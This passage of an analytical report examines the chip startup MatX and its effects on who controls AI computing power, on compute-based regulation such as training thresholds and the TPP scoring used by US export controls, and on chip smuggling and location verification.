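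Google, which owns the TPU, is the main example of a chip owner supplying a competitor. It has reportedly agreed to sell Anthropic $36 billion worth of chips. A lab that owned MatX might also sell to rivals for the revenue, but it would decide who got the chips, when and at what price, and it could keep the newest ones for itself.

### The factories

MatX would do little to reduce the concentration in chip manufacturing, where it would be one more customer competing for limited output. Pope told Collison that a new fab costs roughly $10 billion, while developing a chip costs about $100 million. That hundredfold difference helps explain why chip design has attracted so many startups and leading-edge manufacturing has not.

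If MatX and others pushed down Nvidia's profits, some of the profit Nvidia lost could go to the manufacturers, since more designers would be bidding for the same wafers and memory. Pope thinks TSMC has so far charged less than a monopolist could, and that this is one reason it has stayed ahead. As a small company, MatX deals with TSMC mostly through an intermediary that does much of the final design work and already has a relationship with the factory.

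The manufacturers and their affiliates are also becoming investors. Udinmwen reported that SK Hynix has invested in Etched, and *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that VentureTech Alliance, a fund linked to TSMC, has too. Coatue, which may finance MatX's supply of parts, owns shares in TSMC and in the rival chipmaker Cerebras and has led or co-led a funding round for Anthropic. A chip startup that is independent of Nvidia can still depend heavily on other powerful companies in the same supply chain.

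Anthropic's talks with Samsung could matter more to who controls computing power than anything MatX has planned. If Samsung made a competitive AI processor in large numbers, labs would have an alternative to TSMC, which a MatX chip made by TSMC does not give them.

### Access and performance

The companies that use the chips matter most for control over AI, even if they don't own them. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about $5,700 per chip. The Information puts Anthropic's compute deals over 11 months at $517 billion. Few other companies could sign contracts that large, whoever designs the chips.

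Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a useful way to think about what cheaper compute does to such differences. In their model, a developer invests i dollars, the hardware turns them into b operations, and the algorithms turn those operations into performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better chips improve f_h, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so developers who were already ahead get further. A large lab reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company can afford it later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the lab has more advanced capabilities.

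For illustration, suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of compute, that a lab has $10 billion to spend, and that a startup has $5 million of seed money. If both get chips that are k times better, the difference between them is

c·log(k × 10,000,000,000) − c·log(k × 5,000,000) = c·log(2,000),

where c is a constant. The k cancels out, so a tenfold improvement moves both developers forward and leaves the gap as it was. If only the lab gets the new chips, the gap grows to c·log(20,000).

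The second case looks more like MatX's plan. Pilz and colleagues warn that hardware gains often reach developers unequally, and that companies with custom chips probably get them earlier and at lower cost. They were referring to in-house designs such as Google's, but the point also applies to any chip that only frontier labs have the resources to program.

The access effect is real, and MatX's promise that a seed-funded startup could train a "GPT-4-class model" depends on it. Pilz and colleagues put the reported cost of training GPT-4 at up to $100 million. A tenfold improvement would reduce that to $10 million, still more than the startup in this example has. Better algorithms could provide the rest of the savings, but they might also make MatX unnecessary. One company claims that training a model as good as GPT-3 became about ten times cheaper in two years. At that pace, a GPT-4-class model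 would have cost about $10 million in 2025 and would cost $1 million in 2027, when MatX hopes to ship its first chips. The startup could probably train one then without MatX's help, but the model would be four years behind the frontier.

How much that matters depends on the task. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger model adds little and latecomers catch up. In zero-sum contests such as algorithmic trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot. (That may help explain why Jane Street has invested in two chip startups.)

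### Dispersing power or moving profit

The best argument that competition would disperse power is based on the chip shortage. When chips are scarce, a dominant seller has a lot of influence over who gets them, and a customer that Nvidia turns away or charges too much has few alternatives. More chip designers would give that customer more options. Small companies could also benefit without training a frontier model. They could run open-weight models, whose developers have already paid for the training and published the parameters, and cheap inference would make those models more useful. Even customers who rent a closed model from a lab would benefit if competition between labs forced prices down, though the lab would still control the model and the terms of its use.

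The opposing case is that competition would mostly move profit from Nvidia to its largest customers. A lab could use a credible offer from MatX to get a discount from Nvidia without buying many MatX chips. With a 20% discount, $10 billion buys 25% more computing power. A small company couldn't negotiate the same way, because Nvidia knows that small companies can't afford to switch. The small company would pay the old price while its largest competitors paid less.

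Nvidia's interests strengthen this case. Dylan Patel argues that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is financing neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to create a "multipolar world" of many buyers. Nvidia has an obvious reason to do this, since its biggest customers are designing their own chips. If MatX and these in-house chips greatly reduced Nvidia's profits, it would have less money to support the smaller clouds. MatX, by contrast, needs a few very large customers, at least at first.

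Given MatX's current plans, the second case is more convincing. Control of computing power would be more likely to spread if cloud companies rented out MatX chips with popular open-weight models already running on them. Google already rents out TPUs through its cloud, but it still decides how many to keep for itself.

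## Compute-based regulation and export controls

A government that wants some control over AI can try to regulate data, algorithms, finished models or chips, and chips are the hardest to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute attracts regulators. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip. It is quantifiable, so a regulator can set numerical limits. And a few companies dominate several key steps of the supply chain. Compute governance means using these properties to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence who can build it.

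MatX does not seem to have taken a public position on compute-based regulation or export controls. The US rule on selling chips to China gives Nvidia and AMD products as examples, not MatX's, and the policy debate is mostly about AI chips in general. Any claim about how regulation would affect MatX is therefore an inference.

### More designers, same factories

Of the features that make compute possible to regulate, the concentrated supply chain would be least affected by MatX's success. MatX would still depend on TSMC and the three HBM makers, which in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A government that supervises those few companies can indirectly regulate chip designers, including ones it doesn't know about.

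The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls on chips. Since January 2025, it has required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless they have acceptable evidence that it is not. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a designer can lie about a chip's performance, or order a chip just below a warning level of 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something faster. A factory may not be able to judge a chip's speed from the design file, but it knows which manufacturing process it used and can estimate the number of transistors.

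BIS accepts a statement from a designer it has approved as one form of evidence. Designers have until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval, and BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lets applicants vouch for their own chips for 180 days while they wait. This helps only if the chip is below the performance limits, and MatX's almost certainly won't be.

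Excludability would suffer a little. Sellers can still refuse to ship, but a government would have more of them to supervise, and a startup with a hundred employees will not have Nvidia's compliance department. Detectability depends on electricity use more than on who designed the chips. If a new chip did ten times as much work per watt, a 100-megawatt cluster could shrink to 10 megawatts and become much less conspicuous. (MatX's tenfold claim is about performance per dollar, so the real reduction might be smaller.)

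Of the properties that make compute useful to regulators, specialized chips could weaken quantifiability the most. When most labs used similar Nvidia chips, a count of chips or operations was a fair guide to what a developer could do. Specialized chips differ in number formats, memory and the share of their peak speed that software can use, so these counts are harder to compare. Any unit regulators choose will favor some chip designs.

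### Training thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither threshold adjusts for chip prices, so more developers cross them as chips get cheaper.

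Cheaper compute has opposite effects on regulatory thresholds set in operations and those set in dollars. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million, and better chips then cut the cost to $10 million. A law with a threshold just below 10²⁶ operations would still cover the run, and would now reach developers with only $10 million to spend. A law with a threshold just below $100 million would no longer cover it, even though the resulting model would be just as dangerous. A developer could use almost ten times as many operations as the original run before the dollar threshold applied.

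California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Because a model had to exceed both limits, a tenfold fall in compute prices would have raised the effective threshold to about 10²⁷ operations. The bill let a state agency revise the number of operations from 2027, but it adjusted the dollar figure only for inflation. It also valued compute at average cloud prices, so a private discount from MatX would not have exempted a lab's models, at least until cloud prices fell too.

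Newsom objected that a law aimed at the most expensive models might miss smaller, specialized ones that were just as dangerous. Cheaper chips would strengthen that objection, since more capable models would fall below any fixed training-cost threshold.

A dollar limit is attractive because it spares small developers, which a FLOP limit may not do. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twice the EU's limit. If a seed-funded startup used as much compute to train its own "GPT-4-class model" and offered it in Europe, it would have to accept the duties for models with systemic risk or persuade the European Commission that its model posed none. That seems excessive for a model so far behind the frontier, though better algorithms might keep the startup under the limit, and the Commission can change the limit.

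SB 53 handles this better because it reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a figure that chip prices don't affect. But a revenue test can miss a well-funded lab that has an extremely capable model and almost no sales.

Low-precision arithmetic complicates the counting. Neither law adjusts for the length of the numbers, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. This is less strange than it sounds. A common estimate of training compute is

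FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, whatever number format it uses. Shorter numbers make the run cheaper without changing the count. If they also make the model slightly worse, the count slightly overstates its ability. There is also a difference in wording: SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's text mentions only floating-point ones. A lab that trained partly in whole numbers might try to exploit that.

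Inference is a bigger problem for thresholds, because both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, but not the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. A model often does better if it reasons for longer, makes several attempts or works alongside copies of itself. Cheap inference chips, which MatX expects to sell first, would lower the cost of all three. A model that was just under the limit on release could then become considerably more capable without further training. Regulators could count inference too, but they would have to monitor customers as well as developers.

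### How export controls score a chip

Export controls apply to the hardware, whatever model it runs. BIS scores each chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), defined in BIS's February 2025 correction to the due-diligence rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the input numbers. If a chip supports several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts. A second measure, *performance density*, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimeters.

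| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density tests make it harder to get around the limit with many small, efficient chips.

A hypothetical chip that does 5,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second would have a TPP of 5,000 × 4 = 20,000, more than four times the limit for the stricter category. If it has 800 square millimeters of silicon, its performance density is 25. Adding SRAM would make the chip larger and lower its density, but the chip would stay in the stricter category because a TPP above 4,800 is enough by itself. To get below 4,800, the chip would have to do fewer than 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

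The chips BIS covers include GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and application-specific chips, so a MatX chip would face the same test as one from Nvidia.

Unlike the training thresholds, TPP gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H200 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 16,000. The hypothetical chip does 2.5 times as many operations per second, but because they are 4-bit, its TPP is only a quarter higher. If a model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, TPP understates how much more useful the hypothetical chip is. MatX's work on low precision could widen this gap between TPP and usefulness.

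### Selling and renting chips to China

BIS used to presume that it would deny licenses to sell such chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM.

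The hypothetical chip passes the TPP test. The bandwidth test covers only traffic between the processor and DRAM, so it does not count SRAM. A chip that kept a model's weights in SRAM could therefore produce tokens much faster than one would expect from its official bandwidth. This looks like a gap in the rule, but the MatX One probably could not use it, because MatX aims to match Nvidia on HBM bandwidth and Nvidia's B300 already reaches about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

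In its summary of the rule, BIS also limits the easier review to chips that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) gives the same limit, with a cutoff of January 13. The MatX One was not on sale then and still isn't. The amended regulations themselves contain no such date, so a lawyer might dispute the cutoff. But they do cap the total TPP shipped to China at half of what US customers have received of the same product, which is zero for a chip with no US sales.

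The exporter must also certify that its sales to China won't delay any US order or divert factory capacity from US customers. MatX would struggle to promise that during a shortage. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from every shipment, so chips made in Taiwan must go there first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that President Trump imposed a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips at the same time.

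Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid most of these export controls by renting computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent restricted chips to a customer in China. BIS restricted much of this access on November 19. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the limit applies to linked data centers combined, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings. Data centers that already provide such access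 have 90 days to get a license.

A limit of 12 million TPP would allow 600 of the hypothetical chips. At 40% of peak speed, they would do 10²⁵ operations in about 96 days. Chips using 16-bit numbers would need more than a year under the same limit. The real difference would be smaller because labs usually do some of their training in longer number formats, but a TPP limit still allows more training as low-precision methods improve.

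The November rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, so a US lab with a data center in Malaysia would be a much simpler customer for MatX than a local cloud company. The same BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes no new performance limits for individual chips.

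### Smuggling and location checks

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The hearing was partly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that may have diverted Nvidia chips to China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so, and that to his knowledge Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Senators also wanted to know how many chips had reached China (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*), but nobody has given a reliable public figure.

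Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. MatX would struggle to pay for a similar organization, though it might not need one at first. It plans to sell whole racks to a handful of labs, whose data centers are easy to find, and it has no large network of resellers. Stolen MatX chips would also be less useful than stolen Nvidia chips, because the buyer would need MatX's compiler and kernels that the labs keep secret, while thousands of engineers already know CUDA.

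The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of restricted chips after export. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers away.

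A new vendor would need to give each chip a key that the owner can't extract, write the software that answers the server, and run or rent servers near its customers. The key storage has to be in the design before tapeout. If MatX has left it out and Congress later requires it, the company might have to pay for a second full tapeout. The additional cost should be modest for a chip that already has secure key storage.

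Smugglers could disconnect their chips. The server would detect that a chip had stopped replying, but someone would then have to investigate. A location check also can't show who is renting the chip, so it would not replace the November rule.

### Arguments over export controls

BIS justifies the controls by arguing that China wants advanced AI for weapons, logistics and faster military decisions, that such AI needs a lot of computing power, and that chips exceeding the BIS limits are extremely difficult to make without US technology. A safety argument for the controls is that US labs can more easily slow down to test their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed, when competitors can't quickly overtake them.

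Huang's argument, the main commercial one against strict controls, is that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Customers who can't buy American chips have a reason to pay for alternatives, and their money helps those alternatives improve. The argument serves Nvidia's interests, but that doesn't make it wrong. The controls may also achieve less than their supporters hope. China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best open-weight model is only about half a year behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

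It is hard to know how small that gap would have been without controls. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of compute in the short term. If they are right, Chinese companies were short of compute, which suggests that the earlier restrictions had some effect.

If MatX delivered a tenfold gain to American labs and China could not buy the chip, export controls would withhold far more computing power from China than they do now. But the controls generally don't cover published research, so once MatX publishes its numerical methods, Chinese designers could use them in chips made in Chinese factories and get some of the benefit without importing the chip.
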